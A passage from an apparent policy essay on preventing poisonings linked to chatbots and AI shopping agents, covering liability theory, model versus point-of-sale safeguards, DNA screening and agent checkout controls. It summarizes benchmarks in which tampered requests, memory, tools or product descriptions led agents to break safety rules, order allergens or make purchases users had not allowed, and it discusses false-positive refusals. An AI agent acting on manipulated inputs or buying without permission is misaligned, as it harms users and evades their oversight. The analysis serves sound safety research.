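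Britain's Act left a different gap, in that it did not clearly cover a chatbot that answers one person from its own training. Parliament wrote it for search engines and for services on which users share content. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would do little about careless advice, because the suicide offense requires an intention to encourage or assist. Under the Act, providers assessing content from a bot must consider the intention of whoever controls the bot, and AI developers rarely intend a user's death.

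The Australian codes carry penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but they focus on children and do little for people aged 20 and over, who appear in many poisoning cases. None of these laws specifies what a chatbot must tell a misinformed adult about a hazardous product, so courts have to decide that in negligence suits.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to choose, from the possible defendants, the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and hold it liable. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test. A court should ask which party was best placed both to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the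 comparison.

Suppose 10,000 people a year buy a chemical from a website and ten of them intend to harm themselves. Reviewing every order at $5 each would cost $50,000. If the reviewers identified five of the ten, that would be $10,000 per person found, and they would also inconvenience the harmless customers they wrongly refused. But if the other 9,990 could use a diluted version, taking the pure form off sale would cost very little and would not require identifying anyone.

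On the facts alleged in *Scott*, Amazon is probably the cheapest cost avoider. It knew what it was selling, had received reports of deaths, and could remove the product with little loss to ordinary households. The answer changes if lawful users need the product in its dangerous form. A shop cannot withdraw every painkiller or drain cleaner, and interviewing every buyer would be expensive, so smaller packs or better labels may be cheaper.

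A developer is better placed than a seller to prevent harm when the danger comes from a mistaken belief that the user has revealed. If somebody asks an AI model whether a cleaning product can replace table salt in food, one sentence from the model could prevent a poisoning at almost no cost, whereas the seller would see only an ordinary order. The developer can also spread the cost of a correction across millions of conversations, while a user has no practical way to learn how often the model is wrong.

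When a buyer secretly plans to poison someone else, the cheapest cost avoider may be the buyer rather than either company, since the buyer could avoid the harm by not committing the crime. Criminal law already holds the buyer responsible, but it cannot help if the threat of prison fails to deter him. Calabresi's test also works best when one party is clearly better placed than the others to avoid the harm. If a warning in the chat and a refusal at checkout would each have cost almost nothing, the test gives no strong reason to excuse either company.

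### Who can act as a gatekeeper

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), Reinier Kraakman, another legal scholar, studied when the law should penalize someone for failing to stop another person's misconduct. He described a gatekeeper as a party that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding its cooperation. He thought gatekeeper liability makes sense when ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer and three further conditions hold.

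| Kraakman's condition | Seller | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Private incentives are too weak | One lost sale costs little, but so does ignoring one warning | Bad publicity encourages caution, while competition for users may discourage it |
| The gatekeeper can prevent the harm reliably | For its own sales, although the buyer may find an overseas seller | For its own answers, although the user may try another chatbot or a search engine |
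| It can detect the danger at reasonable cost | Easily for a named product, rarely for an individual buyer | Often when the user reveals a purpose, rarely otherwise |

The complaints in *Scott* support the first condition for sellers. They allege that two other marketplaces removed the chemical in 2019 and 2020, while Amazon did not restrict it until 2022. Private incentives led some companies to act well before others, and customers could still buy the chemical from those that had not yet acted.

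A developer's refusal prevents harm less reliably than a seller's. A pharmacy that refuses to sell a medicine at least keeps that pack from the buyer, but a chatbot user may need only a fact that is printed on a label. A developer's refusal is more useful when the user wants continuing, personal help that is harder to get elsewhere. The case for holding developers liable is therefore stronger when a chatbot coaches someone through dangerous drug use than when it repeats basic facts about a household chemical.

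Kraakman also distinguished bouncers, who exclude people, from chaperones, who monitor a continuing relationship and can interrupt misconduct. A retailer is mostly a bouncer, since it can refuse an order but knows little about the customer. A chatbot could be a chaperone, because a conversation may reveal confusion or distress that the first question did not. Its developer should therefore face more scrutiny over a month of encouragement than over one ambiguous reply.

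Kraakman's gatekeeper theory fits a person in crisis less well, because it concerns wrongdoers and a suicidal person is not one. Turning that person away may prevent a purchase without providing any help. Unlike an ordinary gatekeeper, one dealing with someone in crisis should also offer a way to get care.

Liability can also make developers and retailers too cautious. People can sue over a harmful answer but rarely sue because a chatbot refused to tell them how to store a pesticide safely, so a developer worried only about lawsuits would refuse too often. A retailer might stop selling useful products after a few complaints. Courts could reduce this pressure by treating a well-tested partial answer, with an urgent referral when needed, as evidence of reasonable care. They could give similar weight to a retailer's documented decision to keep selling a product because ordinary buyers had no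 adequate substitute.

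## What two safeguards do together

Unlike a court, which decides after an injury who should have prevented it, a government can plan ahead and put safeguards in the AI model, at the point of sale, or both. AI researchers have debated this choice for years, though mostly in relation to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Upstream or downstream

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. In downstream safety, the traditional approach, engineers assess a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Upstream safety concerns the AI model itself, including whether it produces harmful content, whatever people later build with it. In roughly these terms, a chatbot's refusal is an upstream safeguard and a pharmacist's licence check is a downstream one.

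Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made a well-known case for downstream defenses. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that the danger of a request usually depends on context the model doesn't have. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails people to trick them into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email can look normal, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. An email scanner does better because it can examine the link. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they extend the argument to biological weapons, where they would place defenses at the point when someone tries to obtain the materials.

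The comparison with phishing only partly fits hazardous consumer substances. An email scanner can find the malicious link, but a shop assistant usually has even less evidence of the buyer's purpose than the chatbot did. The case for downstream safeguards is therefore good for pack limits and bans, which don't depend on knowing the buyer's purpose, and much weaker for rules that rely on staff to spot suspicious customers.

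Narayanan and Kapoor also limited their claim mainly to misuse. Their 2024 essay sets aside the harm to people who rely on flawed medical advice, where they think it makes sense to study models. The man with bromism may be one of those people. They later conceded that training a model to refuse can create friction for casual wrongdoers. That friction is a minor obstacle to a professional criminal, but it could matter a great deal to someone in a short crisis.

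Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use the model. He considers blanket statements in either direction unhelpful. That seems right, but it is still hard to decide where the safeguards belong in each case.

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) make a stronger recent case for model safeguards in *Position*. They want developers to set hard limits on a model's behavior that hold even when a user tries to get past them. They treat this as a separate goal from alignment, the wider effort to make a model act as people want, because alignment often depends on context and preferences. They organize these controls into three layers across the model's life, starting with its training data. A limit built into a model also has an advantage over a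 sales law because it applies in every country where people use that model.

Hard limits suit only some questions about household products. A developer can tell a model never to help plan a poisoning, whatever reason the user gives. It can't impose the same ban on most facts about bleach, because a fact that could help a poisoner may also protect a child. Removing facts from the training data is no easier. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), early evidence suggests that removing data works better against complex harmful abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones.

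Developers could also check who is asking, as pharmacists do. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying users, for example through their employer or university, because a verified affiliation is harder to invent than a story. That would help toxicologists whose work triggers a classifier. It would help less with consumer products, because most buyers have no credential to show and a person in crisis may have a genuine one.

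*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for safeguards both in AI models and in society. It traces harm from the development of an AI capability through its spread, its harmful use and the first injury to the wider damage. Model safeguards act early in this sequence. Later, society can make a harmful use harder (avoidance), make it less likely to succeed (defence), or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). Poison control already has examples of each, such as a buyer's licence, a child-resistant cap and an antidote.

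Their main reason for not relying on developers alone is that the number of developers keeps growing. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-3, its leading model of 2020. Some of them release models without safeguards. Restrictions also take useful knowledge away from students and scientists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise expects frontier AI to cause some harm even with safeguards, and recommends preparing society to cope.

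Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a response to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify government limits on what companies may release. They object that such limits create a single chokepoint, and prefer to spread defenses across society, including by tracking access to dangerous materials. But a national sales ban is also a chokepoint if nothing else protects people who buy from abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that spreading defenses requires many institutions to work together, which governments often do badly. Britain's departments, for instance, could not agree who was responsible for sales of sodium nitrite.

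### A formula for the effect

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that each company can make its own component less hazardous without reducing harm in the world. To compare a chatbot with a pharmacy, one therefore has to count the people each protects. A simple formula for a safeguard's effect is

e = c × s × (1 − d)

Here c is the share of at-risk people the safeguard covers, and s is the share of those covered whom it stops. The last term depends on d, the share of stopped people who switch to another source, substance or method and are still harmed.

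Suppose that 1,000 people would come to harm in a year if there were no safeguards. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Safeguard | Covered (c) | Stopped (s) | Do not substitute (1 − d) | Effect (e) | Still harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguard | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 760 |
| Sale control | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.441 | 559 |

If the two safeguards act independently, the share of people still harmed is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂). In the example this is 0.76 × 0.559, or about 0.425, so 425 of the 1,000 people are still harmed. The model protects 240, and the sale control protects 335 of the remaining 760.

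The model safeguard would protect 240 people by itself, but adding it to an existing sale control protects only 134 more, because the sale control already protects the other 106. A developer that reports what its safeguard achieves alone will therefore overstate what it adds in a country with good sales laws. A regulator can likewise overstate what a sale control adds where models already have safeguards.

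Because the formula multiplies three shares, a nearly perfect score on one can't make up for a poor score on another. Raising the share of at-risk users the model stops (s) from 80% to 100% would protect 60 more people. Keeping s at 80% but cutting the share of stopped users who substitute (d) from half to a quarter would protect 120 more. In this example, an explanation that kept that many people from looking elsewhere would add twice as much protection as a perfect refusal rate, yet developers test s far more than d.

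None of the evaluations described earlier measured e for a model safeguard. They measured s on test questions, and nobody knows how many people at risk ask a chatbot first or what they do after a refusal. Studies of sales laws come closer to measuring e because they count deaths and injuries, which already reflect coverage and compliance. But the British paracetamol studies could not show how many people used another method.

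The formula is also too pessimistic about substitution, because it treats every switch to another product as a complete failure. People who switched to ibuprofen or a less toxic pesticide were often safer. If the alternatives in the example were a third as dangerous, the sale control would leave about 433 people harmed instead of 559.

### When the same people slip through

The figure of 425 rests on the strong assumption that the two safeguards protect people independently of each other. If the model protects only people whom the sale control would have protected anyway, it adds nothing and 559 people still come to harm. If the two safeguards protect entirely different people, 319 come to harm.

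Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much shared failures can matter when there are many safeguards. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses. They recommend giving extra weight to a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it fails more often.

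Two safeguards can overlap because they protect the same kind of person. Suppose the 1,000 people are divided into two equal groups. The model protects 48% of one group and nobody in the other, and the sale control protects 80% of one group and 8.2% of the other. Across both groups, their effects are still 0.24 and 0.441. But 511 people come to harm if both safeguards work best on the same group, compared with 339 if they work best on different groups.

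The second pattern is more likely when the users have different problems. A clear warning can stop a misinformed person who would pass any identity check, and a pack limit can protect a person in crisis who never told a chatbot about it. Among people who plan to hurt others, the first pattern seems more likely, because someone patient enough to look for another chatbot is probably patient enough to look for another seller.

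If both safeguards rely on AI, they could miss more of the same cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, explains that when similar models write, defend and test a program, they can all miss the same flaw. It cites research showing that different models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. A marketplace would have this problem if it screened orders with the same model that answers customers' questions. Selling smaller packs would avoid it, because a smaller pack protects people even when the danger goes unrecognized.

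One safeguard can also change how well the other works. A chatbot that explains why a pharmacy limits painkiller sales may persuade a customer to accept the limit. But if it helped a customer find another shop after a pharmacist refused the sale, it would undo the refusal.

### How DNA suppliers combine the checks

Biologists can order custom-made DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes this as the step at which a digital design becomes a physical molecule, which makes it a natural place for a safeguard. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) points out that an order reveals what the customer wants and who the customer is. The seller of a drain cleaner also knows both, but a request for DNA from a dangerous pathogen reveals much more than a request for a common household product.

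Screening of synthetic DNA orders has been voluntary and uneven, and it produces many false positives, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. In June 2026, GEN's *Open Letter* from scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. The White House partly met that call on November 5. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report flagged orders. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

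The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that these duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on AI developers. Developers add their own safeguards, such as Anthropic's biology classifiers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* treats model safeguards and DNA screening as critical chokepoints and warns that both face serious difficulties.

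The field's targets fit the formula well. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied to the suppliers that screen, and dangerous buyers chose a supplier at random, screening would catch about 72% of their orders. Such buyers would not choose at random, so Monrad and colleagues also want to reduce substitution by keeping them from learning which suppliers might let an order through. Another target is to keep DNA cheap and easy for legitimate customers to obtain.

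However, the two layers are not fully independent. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that existing screening tools may fail to recognize some AI-designed sequences, so a failure in the first layer can make a failure in the second more likely. Household products avoid this problem because AI can't change the contents of a factory-filled bottle.

*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK-focused estimate that DNA screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent.

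### False alarms and the burden on ordinary buyers

In the invented example, 600 of the 1,000 people at risk use the AI model. Suppose that other people ask it 1,000,000 ordinary questions about similar products. If the safeguard stops 80% of the people at risk and wrongly stops 1% of the ordinary questions, it makes 480 correct stops and 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than one stop in 20 is correct. Half of the 480 people then substitute, which leaves 240 protected and about 42 wrong stops for each of them. Claude Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of harmless messages about suicide and self-harm in its consumer app. At that rate, the safeguard would still make 4,500 wrong stops.

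A sale rule that applies to everyone raises no false alarms, but it burdens every buyer. If the rule adds two minutes to each of a million ordinary purchases a year, buyers spend about 33,000 extra hours, or 76 hours for each of the 441 people protected. If each wrong stop by the model makes someone spend ten minutes looking elsewhere, the total is about 1,700 hours, or seven hours for each of the 240 people protected. The model safeguard takes much less time per person protected, but 201 more people come to harm than with the sale rule.

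When few people need the product, however, the sale control takes less time per person protected than the model does. This happens below about 92,000 ordinary purchases a year. At 1,000 purchases, the sale control takes less than five minutes per person protected. A strict rule can therefore be easy to justify for a concentrated industrial chemical but not for a common painkiller.

Counting the minutes people lose to safeguards leaves out the worst cases, such as a chatbot's refusal during a poisoning emergency or a long drive to a rural pharmacy. The total also doesn't show how the burden is distributed. A sale rule delays every buyer a little, while a chatbot's mistakes affect a few people.

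Two safeguards that both look for warning signs will usually produce more false alarms than one. If each independently flagged 1% of a million ordinary people by mistake, acting on either flag would affect nearly 20,000 people, while requiring both flags would reduce that to 100. But with the coverage and detection rates in the example, requiring both would stop only 302 of the 1,000 people at risk, before any substitution, compared with 808 for either flag. It would also mean that the developer and the seller had to share records about their customers.

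### When each placement does more

The table shows how many of the 1,000 people still come to harm when one part of the invented example is changed at a time. As before, the two safeguards are assumed to act independently.

| Change to the example | Model alone | Sale control alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 559 | 425 |
| Only 10% of people at risk ask the model first | 960 | 559 | 537 |
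| The sale control covers only 20%, because most sellers are overseas | 760 | 902 | 686 |
| The people are misinformed: the model stops 90% and 10% of them substitute, while the sale control stops 10% | 514 | 937 | 482 |
| The people plan to harm others: 90% substitute after the model stops them and 60% after the sale control does | 952 | 748 | 712 |

If the other numbers keep their original values, the sale control does more than the model as long as it covers at least half of the people at risk. It also stays ahead until about 62% of the people it stops switch to a substitute. These margins are fairly comfortable for a product sold mainly in local shops. They disappear when most harmful sales come from overseas websites, or when the sale control covers nobody because the substance isn't on any list, as with the salt in the bromism case.

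Both safeguards together do better than either alone in every row, but the formula guarantees this, so it doesn't show that a second safeguard is worth having. When only 10% of the people at risk ask the model first, adding the model's safeguard to the sale control protects about 22 more people. If the model still makes 10,000 wrong stops, that is roughly 450 wrong stops for each additional person protected, compared with 75 in the original example. The partial answers described earlier could keep most of the benefit while burdening legitimate users much less, provided they work nearly as well as refusals.

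For misinformed people, the sale control adds little, protecting only 32 more once the model has corrected their mistake. If a pharmacist's question or a warning on the listing raised the share of these people the control stops from 10% to 50%, the two safeguards together would leave about 352 people harmed instead of 482.

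## When the assistant can make the purchase

In the invented example, the chatbot and the shop are separate, and the user has to go from one to the other. A purchasing agent can both answer the question and place the order, so one system may have information about both the reason for the purchase and the exact product. But the seller may never deal with the customer, and an agent can finish in minutes the searching and comparing that might have taken a person an hour.

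### What agents can buy in late 2026

The best-known early attempt was OpenAI's Instant Checkout, launched in September 2025, which let ChatGPT users confirm their delivery details and pay merchants such as Etsy without leaving the app. Sales were weak, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). Walmart customers using Instant Checkout bought at a third of the rate of those who clicked through to its website. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said that merchants would use their own checkouts instead. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Revamps Shopping Features, Drops In-App Checkout* (2026) describes the replacement, which focuses on finding and comparing products. The reported reasons for the change were commercial, so a more popular version could return with the same risks.

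Google's automatic buying, which it introduced in the United States in November 2025, still requires the shopper's approval. A shopper picks a product and a target price. When the price falls to that target, Google asks the shopper to confirm the purchase and delivery details, then pays on the merchant's website. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, introduced a similar feature on October 13, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents* (2026), compatible agents can search a catalog of more than a billion products and fill a basket, but the shopper must approve the amount and payment method before the order goes through.

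Retailers disagree about whether to admit other companies' agents. Meta launched an agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and Amazon began blocking it 12 days later, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026). Walmart said in October that it would admit outside agents, each with its own profile in the customer's account and a spending limit that the customer sets. Some companies fall in between, such as the fashion group Tapestry, which sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases.

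Amazon gave security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Meta's shopping agent (Bishop (2026), *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*), and it plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, points to a commercial motive, since Amazon can sell a human visitor's attention to advertisers. Blocking outside agents also keeps a person in front of the listing and its warnings. But Amazon wants customers to use its own agent, which would give it access to the conversation, the order and the customer's past purchases. Amazon would then be unusually well placed to notice a worrying order, but it would also hold a great deal of private information.

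A shop can block only the software it recognizes. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, visited 555 merchant websites with two programs that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither program could read the home page of 105 sites (18.9%), or of 29% of the retail sites. But an assistant that works inside the user's own browser looks like an ordinary browser to the website. In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent of this kind, whose developer had chosen not to identify it as an agent. Sellers therefore can't assume that a person placed an order, or reliably apply special rules to agents.

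*AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI, Meta, Google and a company called Instinct had launched services that could complete purchases, though their success varied widely between websites. The number of hazardous products these services buy is unknown.

### One order from instruction to delivery

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a drain cleaner. The table compares the checks that exist when a person shops online with those that remain when an agent makes the purchase.

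| Step | Existing check | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Model safeguards in the conversation | Survives, and can now take account of the product |
| Product search | The shopper sees the listing and its warnings | Weakens, because the agent may pass on only a name and a price |
| Basket | Quantity caps; software that looks for odd orders | Caps survive shop by shop; clues from the customer's own browsing vanish |
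| Authorization | The shopper reviews the order | Survives if the user approves each order; vanishes under a standing instruction |
| Payment | Name, card and order history | Mostly survives, although the seller may not know that software placed the order |
| Delivery | Age checks, limits on home delivery, time before arrival | Survives |

The main safety gain comes at the start, when the agent can compare the user's purpose with the product listing. If the man with bromism had told an agent that he wanted to replace the table salt in his food, the agent would have had to compare that purpose with a listing that probably didn't describe a food. An agent could make that comparison almost instantly and ask one question before buying anything.

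This works only if the same system receives information about both the user's purpose and the product. The user may have explained the purpose to another company's chatbot, or in a conversation that the agent can't access. A user who already knows what to buy may give the agent only a product name, in which case the developer has little more evidence of the purpose than the shop does.

A less obvious weakness of the product search is that it can leave out hazard warnings. British and European labeling rules require an online advertisement for a hazardous mixture to state the type of hazard if the public can buy the product without first seeing its label. The rules rely on the customer reading the page. But an agent can load a page full of warnings, pick the cheapest suitable bottle and report only the price, so the customer doesn't see a warning until the bottle arrives.

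Most current services ask the user to authorize the order. This protects people from an agent's mistakes and unwanted spending, but a person in crisis who has asked for a product will approve it. A spending limit is not much help either, since many hazardous household products cost less than a restaurant meal.

A user might give an agent a standing instruction to keep the house stocked with everyday items, including painkillers, and the agent might reorder them on schedule even if nobody had used the last pack. This could slowly undo the protection that pack limits give, even if nobody in the household intended harm. It would be sensible for the agent to leave medicines that are dangerous in overdose out of automatic reordering and ask the user before each purchase.

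The agent makes ordering faster but doesn't change the delivery time. Many overdoses are impulsive, so a parcel that takes two days still leaves time for a crisis to pass. Services that deliver medicines within the hour leave much less time, and an agent would reduce it further by speeding up the order.

A shop's refusal also prevents less harm if the agent then tries another shop. In the invented example, the sale control alone left 559 of 1,000 people harmed when 30% of those it stopped found a substitute. That number would rise to 748 if agents raised the share to 60%, and fall to 433 if agents treated a refusal to sell a hazardous product as final and the share dropped to 10%. These figures assume that everyone shops through an agent, which is far from true today, but they show how much the harm depends on what the developer tells the agent to do after a refusal. An agent should also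 apply any quantity cap to the whole request, across all the shops it visits.

### The reach of OpenAI's commerce policy

OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated on September 29, 2026, contain the clearest company rule on hazardous products. They bar merchants from listing dangerous chemicals, including "highly toxic, poisonous, corrosive, radioactive, or otherwise acutely hazardous substances". They also exclude prescription-only medicines, supplements, bomb precursors and recalled products.

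OpenAI doesn't specify which substances or strengths its ban on acutely hazardous substances covers. Many drain cleaners are corrosive and many pesticides are poisonous, so a literal reading would remove ordinary products that big hardware and general stores list on ChatGPT, while a looser reading would keep most of them. The ban also fits the bromism case poorly, because it covers acute hazards and the salt made the man ill over three months. Since the policy names prescription-only medicines, it appears to allow unlimited purchases of over-the-counter painkillers, the products for which research best supports quantity limits.

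A more serious gap is in the policy's scope. OpenAI applies these standards to product listings and merchants in its own shopping features. The policy doesn't address purchases an agent makes by filling in the order form on a shop's website. In principle, then, OpenAI could keep a poison out of its shopping results while its browsing agent bought the same product from a shop.

OpenAI's general usage policies, its models' safety training, and the laws where the seller operates still apply to that purchase. But the training helps only if the model recognizes a danger, and household chemicals can be sold legally. Britain's 2023 Regulations do not mention purchasing agents.

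Google uses a different rule. Brannon (2026), in *How to prepare for and safeguard AI-driven online alcohol sales*, reports that direct checkout in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, excludes any product that requires an identity check, such as alcohol. Brannon helps to run a firm that sells online search services, so he has an interest in the subject. The rule is easy to apply, but it relies on lawmakers having already spotted the danger. Anyone can buy a reportable poison in Britain without showing identification, so this rule alone wouldn't exclude one.

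OpenAI could extend its list of banned goods to the browsing agent, but a complete ban would be hardest on people who depend on an agent to buy products such as drain cleaner because they can't easily use a website or get to a shop. For ordinary household products, it would be better to let the agent find the product, explain the hazard and leave the final step of the purchase to the user.

### What tests of agents have measured

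Recent tests of agents have used kitchen appliances, skincare, allergens, clothes and hotel rooms. None of the four main tests reports results for hazardous consumer substances, so they provide only indirect evidence about poisonous products.

The test closest to the bromism case is a set of hazard questions in *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Experts wrote 48 shopping requests that each contained a danger the customer hadn't noticed. In one, the customer wants a microwave oven and mentions in passing that they usually cook with steel pans. A system passes if it recognizes the danger and responds with a suitable warning or a safer option. Human experts passed 77% of the questions. GPT-5.2 passed 35%, GPT-5 37%, and the best system, ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, just under 38%.

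Those results are worrying because the customers were honest and their requests contained the necessary facts. The systems were good at finding products that roughly matched a description but bad at detecting reasons the customer shouldn't use them. A misinformed buyer needs a system that can detect those reasons. However, the published examples involve appliances and skincare, and a model may detect the hazard of a poison more easily than that of a steel pan.

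*Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 750 tasks from simulated food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. Each task was tampered with to make the agent break a safety rule, by altering the user's request, the information from shops, the agent's memory, the replies from its software tools or its basic instructions. Averaged over all the tasks, the agents broke the rules between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on the agent.

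Three of the 15 rules are relevant here. Agents had to refuse to buy illegal items, get the user's final confirmation before paying, and never order food or medicine containing something the user was known to be allergic to. In one illustrated case, the agent recognized the user's allergy but ordered the product anyway after the researchers had altered its description. A dishonest seller could mislead an agent in a similar way by describing a poison as harmless. No rule covered poisons that are legal to sell.

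Zheng and colleagues also tested a simple defense on the delivery tasks by putting the safety rules in the agent's instructions. The average failure rate fell from 20.3% to 4.6% when the attack came through the user's request, and from 11.1% to 4.4% when it came through shop information. It stayed above 43% when the researchers had tampered with the agent's tools or basic instructions. A written rule about hazardous products would therefore probably help with ordinary shopping, but it can't make up for a compromised agent.

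An agent can do harm even when its instructions are harmless. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen as a person would, on 300 tasks where the danger appeared only in the surroundings or as the agent carried out the task. Most agents produced a harmful outcome in more than 90% of tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in 73%. The study ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run ended badly, so these rates are higher than a single attempt would give. Its 12 categories include phishing, malware and fraud, but not hazardous substances.

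Two of the paper's findings apply to shopping better than its rates do. The models mostly showed caution in the first few steps and rarely later, but a shopping agent may not learn that a product is dangerous until it reaches the listing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate of harmful outcomes also rose to 92.7% in a system where one model divided up the task and another carried out the parts, because each part looked innocent. If a developer builds a system in which one model is told that a customer wants to put a chemical in food but sends another only the product name, the second model lacks the customer's purpose, just as a shop does when the customer has told only a chatbot.

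The fourth study, *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026), examines when an agent may buy without checking first. Fifteen people read shopping cases that described a customer's preferences and budget, then decided as that customer whether the agent should buy, ask first or not buy. All 270 cases were about clothes or hotels. Even when the product suited the customer, was in stock at a normal price and could be returned, 37 of 63 judgments were against an automatic purchase.

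When told that the customer didn't want interruptions, the 16 models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where people had not allowed it. When product information was missing or contradictory, the models nearly always refrained from buying if told to buy only when certain, but did so only about 60% of the time if told simply to buy the best match. In 60% of the purchases they made on poor information, the model had itself recorded that the evidence was missing or in conflict.

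An explicit limit worked far better. The models almost never bought when the price exceeded the customer's stated maximum. Safeguards for poisons could use the same kind of limit, since a rule like "always ask before buying anything on this list" is closer to a price ceiling than to a judgment about whether a purchase seems wise.

Shimizu and colleagues also tested a separate, cheaper model that checked the product information before each purchase and made the agent ask for confirmation when that information was inadequate. This prevented every purchase based on inadequate information. With the most permissive instruction, the agent asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 when it had to ask every time. The checker looked for the same flaw that the researchers had inserted, so a real shop would be a harder test.

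| Test | Closest goods to a hazardous substance | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Tou and colleagues | Appliances and skincare that are unsafe for the stated use | Best system noticed the danger in 38% of questions; experts in 77% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Medicine containing a known allergen; items the law prohibits | Agents broke safety rules in 25% to 60% of manipulated tasks |
| Ding and colleagues | None | Most agents produced harm in over 90% of tasks with harmless instructions |
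| Shimizu and colleagues | None; clothes and hotels only | Models bought in 39% to 87% of cases where people had not allowed it |

Most of the models in the first three studies date from 2025, and none of the four studies includes the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may do considerably better. A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could set up a mock shop that sells ordinary household products, give agents requests from each of the four kinds of user, and count the dangerous orders that went through and the harmless orders that failed.

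### Controls at the agent's checkout

**Machine-readable hazard labels.** A shop can add a field to its product data that marks an item as hazardous and lists the conditions of sale. Brannon recommends this for alcohol, along with checks inside the ordering system, because an agent may never load the page with the shop's age warning. The same field could include a plain instruction, such as "not for eating", that the agent would have to show the user.

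Shops may not supply such labels without pressure. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed 330 online stores, only 18 published enough information to work out the full cost of an order. If so few shops publish a complete price that an agent can use, many will probably leave a voluntary hazard field blank. Overseas sellers have even less reason to fill it in, and the Risky-Bench results show that false product information can mislead an agent. Developers should therefore also compare product names and ingredients with official lists, such as Britain's lists of regulated and reportable substances. A label helps protect a misinformed buyer, and the other controls depend on it because an agent has to recognize a hazardous product before treating it differently.

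For a labeled product, a mandatory handover would require the agent to fill the basket and stop. The user would see the product, quantity and warning on the shop's own page and place the order themselves. Shopify's approval step already does part of this, but the approval it requires covers the amount and payment method. Adding the hazard would make it a safety check as well.

Asking before every purchase would make agents tiresome to use, so Shimizu and colleagues looked for a more selective rule. Hazardous products are a small part of most people's shopping, so always asking before buying them would be much less annoying. If the extra step took half a minute, it would add about 8,300 hours across a million orders, a quarter of the time that the two-minute sale rule took in the earlier example.

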